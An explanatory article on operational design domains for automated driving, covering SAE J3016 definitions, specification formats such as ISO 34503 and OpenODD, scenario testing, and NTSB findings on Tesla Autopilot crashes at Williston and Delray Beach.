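# Operational design domains as limits on the inputs an AI system may receive

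## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a driving automation system. These conditions can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. ASAM, a standards body for the vehicle industry, gives two examples. A low-speed shuttle may have a domain of fixed urban routes that it shares with pedestrians and cyclists. A system that drives on motorways may have a domain of only four-lane divided roads in dry conditions.

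Operational design domains began with cars. Engineers now also write them for trains, ships and farm machinery, and some researchers propose them for general-purpose AI models, which have no single intended use. Nobody can show that a system works everywhere, so the maker names the conditions in which it should work and tests it there. If a driver ignores the limit or fog comes down halfway through a trip, whether the limit protects anyone depends on what the maker has declared and who enforces it.

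### The definition in J3016

The usual definition comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the domain as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent, such as lane markings or roadworks.

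"Operating conditions" include aspects of the vehicle's own operation, such as its speed, as well as its surroundings. One of the document's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a freeway feature that needs slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no construction. SAE International states that a feature has one domain, however many variables go into it, and that the feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. The freeway feature is therefore outside its domain when it is snowing, even if traffic is slow and the lane markings are perfect.

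Each driving feature in a car has its own operational design domain. A highway assistant and an automatic parking function in the same car have different domains, so whether the car is inside its domain depends on which function is on.

The words "specifically designed to function" refer to the manufacturer's intention. The manufacturer determines the domain, and J3016 notes in a footnote that business considerations such as revenue potential, as well as technical limits, may shape it. A robotaxi company might leave out a suburb because its cars cannot handle the roads or because too few people there would pay for a ride, and the declared boundary would be the same in both cases. J3016 supplies a vocabulary and imposes no requirements, and SAE International warns against using it to call a system unsafe or non-compliant.

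The wording of the definition took a few years to settle. The first version of J3016, in January 2014, used the term "driving mode", which SAE International later dropped as imprecise because it left out many of the relevant conditions. ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* still quotes an intermediate definition that mentions driving modes. The core of the present definition dates from the June 2018 revision, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The April 2021 revision kept that core and mainly clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). That edition is still current. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the German standards institute's entry for the project.

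### Who drives at each level

J3016 sorts features into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how they divide driving between person and machine. Four of the levels matter here.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout because the feature recognises only some of the objects and events that call for a response. The driver has to notice and respond to the rest, and also judge whether the feature should be on at all. Level 2 features do have operational design domains. However, SAE International notes that makers design Level 3 and 4 features to monitor and enforce their own limits, while J3016 sets no such expectation for Levels 1 and 2, so a Level 2 feature's limits may be documented but not enforced by the system.

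Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while engaged. With a Level 3 system, the person may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over. When the vehicle is about to leave its domain, or something breaks, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. Under J3016, this person is the "fallback-ready user" even if they have fallen asleep in the driver's seat, because the role is set by the system's design.

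A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over, so everyone on board is a passenger. If the vehicle is about to leave its domain and nobody takes the wheel, the system brings it to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside. Waymo's driverless taxis are the familiar example, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses them as the point of comparison for Level 5. A Level 4 system can still drive itself only within its domain. If the freeway ends while the passenger is asleep, a Level 4 freeway feature stops the car instead of driving the passenger home.

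A Level 5 system has no domain limit. It can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any road conditions that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage. It may still have to pull over in a white-out or a flood, as a human would. SAE International would still count a system confined to the United States as Level 5 if the reasons for confining it were legal or commercial rather than technical.

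The level does not measure how much a system can do. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because little can happen there. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is far harder to build. J3016 acknowledges that the division of work and the operating conditions are separate, and that it combines them in one scale for simplicity. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, think this is a mistake and want future taxonomies to describe the two separately. Their evidence is thin (a three-hour workshop with seven experts, and a reading of some media and manuals), but the point needs little more, since SAE International itself says that an accurate description of a feature has to give both its level and its domain.

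### Conditions are not inputs

A domain lists conditions of the world, such as "fair weather" or "no construction". The driving software's inputs are camera images, radar returns and other sensor readings, not the conditions themselves. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) distinguishes conditions from sensor data by treating a scene as a set of values for the domain's parameters together with the data from all the sensors.

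The domain is a set *D* of permitted conditions, which engineers usually picture as a region in a space with one dimension per parameter. The system is inside the domain when the current conditions, *c*, are in *D*. This doesn't directly limit the sensor readings, *x*, but it makes some of them unlikely, since a camera will seldom record a snow-covered road if the domain excludes snow. Any one *c* is compatible with an enormous number of different *x*. For example, a dry motorway at noon may have a mattress in the middle lane, or a lorry with a life-size cyclist painted on its back.

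J3016 includes an example in which the input is unusual but the road, weather and time of day have not changed. A Level 4 vehicle detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote worker looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed.

The maker could add "no loose objects on the road" to the domain, but then something would have to check the road for loose objects, and telling a bag from an obstacle is the task the system had trouble with. A domain works best when its conditions are easier to check than the driving problem is to solve, such as the vehicle's position or the time of day.

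A second gap is that a domain specifies what may occur but not how often. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, the figure is 90.7%. Both testers used only animals the classifier was meant to recognise. Likewise, a car whose domain includes both sunshine and light rain may have a different accident rate in Bergen than in Seville, even if it never leaves its domain. The rate will not be zero in either place. Wiesbrock expects any such recognition system to keep making some mistakes, so a test can support only a statistical judgement.

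### Four cases

Being inside the declared boundary and behaving safely are therefore separate facts, and all four combinations occur.

| | The vehicle behaves safely | The vehicle behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the declared boundary | A driverless shuttle on its permitted route stops for an empty bag and waits for remote advice. | On a permitted motorway, in dry daylight, a car fails to detect a stationary vehicle and hits it. |
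| Outside the declared boundary | A feature that requires visible lane lines keeps its lane over a short faded stretch, using a map and the car ahead. | A driver uses a motorway feature on a road with junctions, and the car runs into a crossing truck. |

The bottom right corner is the case people usually have in mind when they ask for a boundary, and it describes the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The example of faded lane lines comes from J3016, where even a requirement for "clearly visible lane lines" allows some flexibility. SAE International does not necessarily count a brief lapse in their visibility as leaving the domain, because the system can compensate for it. If the lines stay obscured for longer, the Level 3 system in the example asks the person to take over.

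The boundary of an operational design domain does not protect against failures inside it. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The last two requirements cover vehicles that leave the domain. Safety inside the domain needs its own evidence, and where that evidence falls short, the guidance suggests restricting the conditions further. This works if the failures cluster around an identifiable condition, such as low sun. If they are scattered across ordinary days on ordinary roads, only excluding the whole domain would remove them.

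The four cases involve three things that the literature does not always keep separate: the domain the maker has declared, the conditions present now, and the conditions the system can handle. ASAM first describes the domain informally as the environment where a vehicle "can drive safely". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise equates the domain with the conditions in which the vehicle is capable of operating. Both treat the conditions a vehicle was designed for as the conditions it can handle. FAME's European glossary entry, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), contains a different error. It keeps the J3016 definition but lists "current operational domain" as a synonym, which confuses the conditions the maker planned for with the conditions present now.

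Suppose a manufacturer declares an operational design domain that covers rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, but one car has a dirty camera lens and can cope with only 4. If rain is falling at 6 millimetres an hour, the conditions will pass a check against the declared domain, even though the rain is heavier than that car can handle.

### Three ways to uphold a boundary

A declared boundary has no effect on a vehicle until somebody or something upholds it.

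The simplest way to keep a system within its domain is to instruct the user. The maker writes the limits down, typically in the owner's manual, and leaves the driver to observe them. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a standard that requires the manufacturer to supply a defined domain and makes the operator responsible for using the system only within it. This works only if the user has read the limits, remembers them and chooses to comply. Many people may not know even roughly what the limits are. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market.

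Alternatively, the system can enforce the limit itself by refusing to start, or by handing over control or stopping when the conditions lapse. J3016 assumes this kind of enforced boundary at Levels 3 and 4. A common form is the geofence, a map-based limit that lets a feature operate only in listed places. An enforced boundary doesn't rely on the driver to comply, but the system must be able to measure the conditions. A car can compare its position with a map fairly easily, but it is harder to establish that a road is in "optimal" repair, another of the conditions in J3016's examples.

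Finally, an outside authority can hold the maker to a boundary, for example by approving a vehicle only for certain roads or by demanding proof that its limits work. J3016 is voluntary, but binding rules are being introduced. In June, China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. In August, China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported a mandatory Chinese national standard. An authority can compel the maker, whereas a manual can only advise the driver, but the authority still needs a boundary precise enough to check. A limit such as "fair weather" is hard for an inspector to check.

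## Writing the boundary so that it can be tested

An inspector can check "less than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, averaged over one minute", but not "fair weather". To write a boundary that can be checked, the maker chooses the attributes of the world that matter and gives each a measurable range. The maker then decides how to treat attributes the document leaves out, forbids dangerous combinations, and derives test scenarios from the finished boundary.

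To illustrate these steps, suppose a maker is designing a feature for motorways and describes the world with six attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | motorway, slip road, rural road, city street | motorway |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow | dry, light rain |
| Light | daylight, low light, darkness | daylight, low light |
| Speed | up to 60, 60–90, 90–110, over 110 km/h | up to 60, 60–90 km/h |
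| Traffic | light, moderate, dense | all three |
| Work zone | present, absent | absent |

These values form 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 combinations. The domain allows 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 24 of them, or one in sixty. Each of the 24 is still very broad. For example, "Motorway, dry, daylight, up to 60 km/h, dense traffic, no work zone" covers traffic jams on any sunny day.

### The published formats

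Makers rarely write the boundary from scratch. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as report DOT HS 812 623, sorts conditions into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits and traffic), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Makers can use these categories as a checklist. At least one proposed taxonomy for general-purpose AI follows the same model.

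Khastgir (2020) wrote PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, for BSI, the British standards body. It regrouped the material under three headings: scenery, which is fixed; environmental conditions; and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), adopted the three headings and added rules for writing a definition, which must be readable by people, have objective boundaries, and state what it includes, excludes or allows only under certain conditions. That left PAS 1883 with little to specify, so BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) turned it into a guide to applying the ISO standard. The guide covers in more detail how rain and wind vary over time and distance. BSI also added attributes to the taxonomy for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable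 road users.

All of these documents are written for people to read. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticizes earlier definitions of the domain for relying on ambiguous terms and proposes a formal one. ASAM's OpenODD is a language for describing the domain so that a program can work out whether a given situation is inside it. Shakeri notes that ASAM does not intend it as another taxonomy, so the user brings a list of attributes from elsewhere. OpenODD supports several notations, including spreadsheets, YAML (a plain-text data format), and the language that many engineers already use to write test scenarios (ASAM, 2025). Volkswagen has begun to apply OpenODD at its American robotaxi affiliate, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

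One use of such a language is to compare a vehicle's limits with the conditions in a place. ASAM gives the example of an imaginary city where traffic moves at up to 60 km/h and can be dense, and where cyclists, fog and snow all occur. An imaginary vehicle has a top speed of 50 km/h, can handle at most medium traffic, cannot handle cyclists, and is designed only for sun and rain. Its lower top speed alone would not rule it out, since a slow car can cope with faster traffic around it, but because of the other differences it may not drive itself in this city.

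The "operating envelope specification" comes from *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST compares an operational design domain to a résumé because it describes what the vehicle can do. The specification contains everything in the domain and adds criteria for judging how well the vehicle performs.

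| Format | What it adds | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 US framework | A checklist in six categories | The original 2018 report |
| BSI's PAS 1883 | Numerical bands for weather and light in 2020; now advice on applying ISO 34503 | Guide of 13 March 2025 |
| ISO 34503 | An international taxonomy, with rules for writing definitions | First edition, August 2023 |
| ASAM OpenODD | A language that programs can read | 1.0.0, 3 April 2025 |
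| NIST's operating envelope specification | Performance criteria | Special Publication 1900-301, December 2021 |

### Choosing attributes and giving them numbers

The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* suggests choosing the domain's attributes by asking what limits the system. If the cameras work poorly when bright sunlight hits them at an angle, the domain needs an attribute for lighting. The same applies to limits on the vehicle's own performance, such as its stopping distance. Starting from the system's limits is better than copying a published list, because published lists differ. DGITM (2022), the French government's infrastructure and transport directorate, compared several national and international approaches. All of them described the fixed surroundings, typically the geometry of the road, but they differed on whether the domain should include visibility and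 traffic density.

The next step is to give each attribute a range. "Heavy rain" becomes a range only when somebody attaches numbers to it. In Khastgir's bands, light rain is below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate rain is 2.5 to 7.6, and heavy rain is 7.6 to 50, with "violent rain" and "cloudburst" above that. Makers may choose different bands. In an example in ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, rain is heavy above 5 millimetres an hour if the drops are more than a millimetre across. Rain falling at 6 millimetres an hour in drops that large is therefore moderate in Khastgir's bands and heavy in ASAM's example, so two makers who both exclude "heavy rain" may have declared different boundaries.

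Khastgir requires the maker to state the period and area over which a numerical rain limit applies, because rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres. If the limit is 10 millimetres an hour averaged over a minute, a car can drive through a ten-second burst at 60 millimetres an hour without exceeding it, provided the rest of the minute is dry. Wind needs two figures, an average over several minutes and a three-second gust. The Beaufort wind scale strictly applies ten metres above open, flat ground, well above the roof of any car.

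Bands can also be too wide. Khastgir defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux, night as less than 1 lux, and low ambient light as everything in between. The motorway example uses the same three levels. "Low light" therefore covers both a gloomy afternoon and a lit motorway at midnight, although a camera may work well in one and badly in the other.

ISO requires makers to define attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still within their limits. But some attributes have a unit that no instrument on the vehicle can measure. Snowfall rates, for example, are difficult to measure directly, so Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see (heavy snow means less than 500 metres). A distance based on human eyesight applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, which excludes radar. Road friction is even harder to measure, because a car often can't detect an icy patch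 until it drives onto it.

The maker can replace an attribute the car cannot measure, such as the absence of ice, with one it can. A minimum air temperature might serve, but it would exclude many dry winter roads and still include a shaded bridge that stays frozen into a mild morning. The maker could instead require the camera to detect lane markings at least 80 metres ahead. The car can check that easily, but a city council planning where the car should go cannot tell from a weather forecast which roads will qualify.

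Specialists also get details wrong. A worked example in Khastgir's specification allows curves with a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m, which literally means a radius of under two millimetres. Presumably the intended limit was on curvature, which would mean a radius of more than 500 metres. Another example, from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, has a checklist and a text version. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", which is vague, and the text permits them without mentioning depth. A person would probably work out what the writer meant in either example, but a program would apply the limits as written.

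### What holds for everything the maker left out

No definition mentions everything, so each needs a default for what it leaves out. ASAM offers a permissive mode and a restrictive mode. In permissive mode, the domain includes everything in the taxonomy except what the maker has excluded, so a blank definition allows all of it. In restrictive mode, the domain includes only what the maker has included, so a blank definition allows nothing. Individual statements can include or exclude particular items in either mode.

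The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" are easy to get backwards. ASAM notes that a lawyer would call "the court allows act x" permissive. The same sentence is restrictive in OpenODD because it implies that unmentioned acts remain forbidden.

Suppose the taxonomy includes tunnels, but the maker of the motorway feature forgets about them. Under a permissive definition, the feature is allowed to drive into tunnels it wasn't designed for, which could cause a crash. Under a restrictive one, it isn't allowed to drive in tunnels until somebody adds them, which mostly causes complaints. ASAM recommends considering restrictive mode for the definition as a whole. Its example of a permissive oversight is lane width. If the maker doesn't specify one, the domain includes lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are probably too narrow for an ordinary car.

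A condition missing from the taxonomy is harder to classify. Suppose a crashed tanker has covered a dry motorway in firefighting foam, and no taxonomy has an entry for foam. According to a British project that catalogued test scenarios, quoted by ASAM, the foam is clearly outside the domain under a restrictive definition, since nobody specifically designed the system to function in it. Under a permissive definition, it is unclear whether the foam is allowed.

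On paper, that is a good argument for the restrictive mode. It does much less for the car. The software works out whether it is inside the domain from the attributes it has:

inside = *f*(road type, weather, light, speed, traffic, work zone)

Foam does not appear in *f*, so *f* gives the same answer whether or not there is foam on the road. On a dry day with no work zone, that answer is "inside" in both modes. The restrictive definition does not stop the car, but it helps an investigator decide afterwards that the car should not have been driving there.

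No one can apply the restrictive rule literally either, because every road has features that no taxonomy lists, such as the pictures on its billboards. If every unlisted feature put a road outside the domain, no car would ever be inside it. Somebody has to judge which omissions matter, using the same judgement that went into choosing the attributes.

A restrictive definition can also contain permissive parts. Under ISO's rules, a maker who allows a broad attribute allows everything that falls under it, so a domain that allows "rainfall" without further detail includes cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain, the maker has to say so. Similarly, when a maker names a geofenced zone, everything inside it belongs to the domain unless the maker explicitly excludes it.

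### Forbidden combinations

In the motorway example, each attribute has its own list of allowed values, and any allowed value of one attribute may occur with any allowed values of the others. The domain is therefore a product of six sets, *D* = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*₆. Real limits seldom have this form, because the safe values of one attribute often depend on another. A car needs more room to stop on a wet road and at higher speed, so a speed that is safe in the dry may be unsafe in the rain.

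Khastgir gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 miles an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A checklist with one line per attribute cannot express such a rule. Khastgir's sample checklist marks motorways as acceptable, and only the textual version adds that they are unacceptable in rain, so someone who read only the checklist would miss that restriction.

ISO 34503 and OpenODD both support conditional statements. The maker of the motorway feature could write, "In light rain and low light, no faster than 60 km/h." This forbids one combination of rain, light and speed at each of the three traffic densities, which removes 3 of the 24 combinations and leaves 21. Every value that was allowed before is still allowed in at least one combination.

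Conditional rules are easy to get wrong. In one of ASAM's draft examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. One version of the code rules out the higher speeds in heavy fog, then lists the lower speeds as suitable "except when" there is heavy fog. Taken literally, the two lines permit no speed in heavy fog, not even zero. Software can detect a contradiction like this, and ASAM recommends building checkers into the tools, but they cannot detect a necessary rule that the maker left out.

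That is the more serious problem, because the maker has to know which combinations are dangerous, and testing is supposed to find that out. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) warn in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* that a combination of factors can produce unexpected and dangerous results even when engineers have dealt with each factor separately.

### From the domain to a set of tests

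A test scenario combines conditions from the domain with events, such as another car cutting in or braking hard. With eight such events, the 24 allowed combinations in the motorway example become 192 tests. ISO also calls for tests across and outside the boundary. Outside it, the feature should not start, which can be tested in 1,416 combinations. To test crossings, the maker can begin with any of the 24 allowed combinations and change one attribute to a forbidden value. The table has ten forbidden values, so there are 240 ways to leave the domain in a single step.

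Testers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination, hoping that most faults depend on only one or two conditions. In the motorway example, road type and work zone are fixed, and the other four attributes produce 30 pairs of values, which six tests can cover.

| Test | Weather | Light | Speed | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | daylight | 60–90 km/h | light |
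| 2 | light rain | low light | up to 60 km/h | light |
| 3 | dry | low light | up to 60 km/h | moderate |
| 4 | light rain | daylight | 60–90 km/h | moderate |
| 5 | light rain | daylight | up to 60 km/h | dense |
| 6 | dry | low light | 60–90 km/h | dense |

This is a large reduction, and six tests is the minimum, since three traffic densities and two kinds of weather already make six pairs. If the car always fails at 60–90 km/h in low light, it will fail test 6.

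Now suppose that the car fails only in light rain, in low light, at 60–90 km/h, perhaps because lamps reflecting off the wet road confuse the camera and the car has too little time to recover. Test 2 has the rain and the low light, but at low speed; Test 4 has the rain and the speed, but in daylight; and Test 6 has the low light and the speed, but on a dry road. The car passes all six tests because none combines all three conditions. The conditional rule would have forbidden exactly that combination, but a maker who relied on these tests would never learn that the rule was needed.

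Twelve tests cover every set of three values, but with only 24 combinations the maker might as well run them all. Larger domains have too many combinations for that. Even testing every combination would use only one or a few points from each band, so it could miss a fault that appears at 88 km/h but not at 65. And because the tests give rare and common conditions equal weight, the share that a car passes does not estimate its accident rate, as Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs illustrates.

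The tester also needs to know what counts as a pass, because a car that brakes hard for every shadow might complete all 24 combinations without hitting anything. ISO leaves basic test procedures out of its standard, so the envelope specification's performance criteria are useful here. *Feature Description for Assessing Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Griffor, Hajjaj and colleagues, 2024) goes further with what NIST calls behaviour specifications, which set out in measurable terms what the car should do.

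### The attributes nobody listed

Every count so far depends on the six attributes at the start. If the maker left out one that matters, the tests won't cover it either.

Koopman and Fratrik set out to show how much a typical list omits. They started from 2017 US government guidance, which named roadway types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". From their work on autonomous vehicle projects, they found that the "other" constraints could be extensive. Their own list includes electromagnetic interference, communication delays, the age of the map, and local customs about who gives way. It also includes temporary traffic rules, such as those for a hurricane evacuation, and regional oddities, such as blue stop signs and horizontal traffic lights. A geofence does not remove these concerns, and on the page for their talk, Koopman and Fratrik stress that validating a self-driving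 car takes much more than geofencing.

Besides the attributes of the domain, Koopman and Fratrik list three groups of factors: objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults such as a mud-covered sensor. They argue that developers must generally either show that the system handles each combination across all four groups or declare it out of bounds. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten more yes-or-no attributes would increase the combinations in the motorway example from 1,440 to 1,474,560.

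Most of these are unlikely, but Koopman and Fratrik argue that they still matter, because in a large fleet unlikely things happen to some vehicle all the time. If a hazard turns up once in a million kilometres, and a company runs 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day, one of the cars will meet it about every five days.

The list rests on two engineers' experience rather than a systematic survey, and it does not show how many crashes each omission causes. Its length is still good evidence against short lists. A six-attribute domain is incomplete if it lacks even one relevant attribute, and Koopman and Fratrik supply dozens. They describe their list as "almost certainly incomplete", and when they republished part of it online, in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), they asked readers what they had missed.

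No format can guarantee that a definition is complete. ASAM accepts that a definition can be complete only relative to some reference list, and that no such list can be exhaustive. A maker can keep adding to the list, which ISO's rules allow, and learn from other companies' mistakes. Koopman and Fratrik hope for a public master list, so that no company has to learn from a crash about a hazard that a competitor already knew about.

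A missing attribute can also make the listed ones unreliable. The motorway feature excludes work zones, but the table has no entry for the age of the map. If the car relies on its map to locate work zones, and a crew began digging this morning, the car will register the work zone as absent and keep driving towards it.

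## Boundaries stated in the manual and left to the driver

Road type is one of the easier conditions for a car to check. By 2016, Tesla's cars could use satellite positioning and commercial road data to identify the type of road they were on. The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on certain types of road, but the software let them switch it on wherever the car could detect lane markings, leaving the choice of road to the driver.

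Much of the public evidence about how this worked in practice comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. It determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. It has no regulatory authority, as Krisher (2021) notes in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, so its recommendations can be ignored by carmakers and by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

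### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. A truck coming the other way turned left across the highway. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car went under the truck's trailer at 74 miles per hour, killing its driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear, the road was dry, and the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

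Highway 27A has four lanes and a wide central strip, so it looks much like a motorway, but it also has junctions and private driveways where traffic can cross. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a vehicle crossing its path, and it did not recognise the truck. Limited-access roads have no crossing traffic because vehicles join and leave only by ramps, so keeping Autopilot on such roads would have made up for this limitation.

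The manual did not state this boundary clearly. On one page, Tesla wrote that Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads". On the next, it referred to highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". Highway 27A is arguably inside the first boundary, as NTSB member Christopher Hart pointed out, but outside the second. Both passages were in a ten-page section with 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

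The NTSB distinguishes "hard constraints", which the system imposes, from "soft constraints", which are cautions to the driver. Autopilot had several hard constraints, such as not switching on unless the driver's seat belt was fastened and limiting cruise control to 45 miles per hour if it could not detect the speed limit. It had no hard constraint on the type of road.

The software did limit the car's speed by road type. The trip began on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classed this road as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 miles per hour over the speed limit. It classed Highway 27A as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 miles per hour. So the car had the data to tell roads apart, but its software classified them differently from the manual. A central divider protects a car from oncoming traffic, but not from a truck that turns through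 a gap in the divider.

Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The longest period between alerts without hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes. The car displayed a "Hold Steering Wheel" message seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but never sounded the second, louder chime. Neither State Road 24 nor Highway 27A has limited access, so if the manual meant limited-access roads, the driver was outside the declared boundary for the whole trip.

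### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Based on this crash, the NTSB argued that operational design domains matter at least as much for Level 2 systems as for higher-level ones, because Level 2 systems have more limitations. It added that drivers may not know the limits or may not follow them, and that cars can already determine whether a road is suitable. The NTSB concluded that a risk of misuse remains unless the system restricts itself to the conditions its maker designed it for.

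In recommendation H-17-41, the NTSB asked six carmakers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to build in safeguards that restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions for which they were designed. In H-17-42, it asked them to find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying the safeguards. It cited support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which had argued that the car should "self-enforce" these limits instead of leaving that job to the driver.

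Hart argued in a concurring statement that a manual could not do this job. Very few owners read the manual, and even fewer people who borrow the car do. Those who read it may forget or ignore it, and some will test how far they can push the system. Hart also objected to the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying, but members of the public may conclude from the name that they can stop paying attention.

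A road limit would probably have saved the driver at Williston. If Autosteer had been unavailable on Highway 27A, he would have had to steer the car himself, so he would probably have been looking at the road and had several seconds to notice a large truck in daylight. This is not certain, because the NTSB could not determine why he was inattentive, and people who are steering for themselves sometimes fail to see trucks too.

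### More warnings, but still no road limit

In September 2016, Tesla updated Autopilot to version 8, which shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel. The type of road now affected when the first warning appeared. On a preferred road at more than 45 miles per hour, the warning came after three minutes if the car was following another vehicle and after two minutes if it was not. After three warnings, Autosteer switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

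This was an improvement. The Williston driver received seven warnings on his last trip, so under the new rule he might well have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck. But the rule did not restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. According to the NTSB, they could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings, and indefinitely if they touched the wheel often enough. Highway 27A would still have counted as a preferred road because it has a central divider. Two minutes is also a long time to wait for a warning, since a car at 74 miles per hour travels almost two and a half miles in that time.

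On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 with its Level 2 system on hit a truck crossing US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. As in the Williston crash, the car went under the trailer and the driver died without braking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives much the same probable cause as for Williston but lists more contributing factors, including Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying such limits.

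The second crash happened more than two years after Tesla tightened the warnings, which is evidence that the new warnings did not make up for the missing road limit. Two crashes are too few, however, to estimate how often drivers take Autopilot onto unsuitable roads.

### Whether a Level 2 system has a domain

Tesla disputed the premise of the recommendation, telling the NTSB that domain limits are "not applicable" to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB quotes this reply in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) and objects that it contradicts J3016, under which a Level 2 system has a limited domain.

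The NTSB is right about the definition. J3016 gives Level 2 features an operational design domain, and Tesla has described one for Autosteer. In a 2023 filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, Tesla stated that Autosteer is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways" (limited-access roads), except when it is operating together with a separate feature called Autosteer on City Streets. The phrase "designed and intended for use" is very close to J3016's "specifically designed to function".

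But J3016 does not establish that the car should enforce the limit, since enforcement is expected only at Levels 3 and 4. Tesla could more defensibly say that Autosteer has a domain, but that the domain is advice to the driver. NHTSA took a similar view in January 2017, when it closed its investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash. It found no defect and noted that the system "requires the continual and full attention of the driver".

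Leaving the choice to the driver has some merit, because the driver can see things that are not on the map. A quiet divided road with a junction every few miles might be an easier place for Autosteer than a crowded motorway with roadworks. If a truck pulls out, an attentive driver will brake even if the car has not detected it.

However, this only works if the driver is attentive and understands what the system cannot do. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and that many drivers do not fully understand these systems. A driver who doesn't know that Autopilot may miss crossing traffic has no reason to be more careful at junctions. The driver may not learn this from experience, because Autopilot can pass hundreds of junctions without trouble as long as nothing pulls out.

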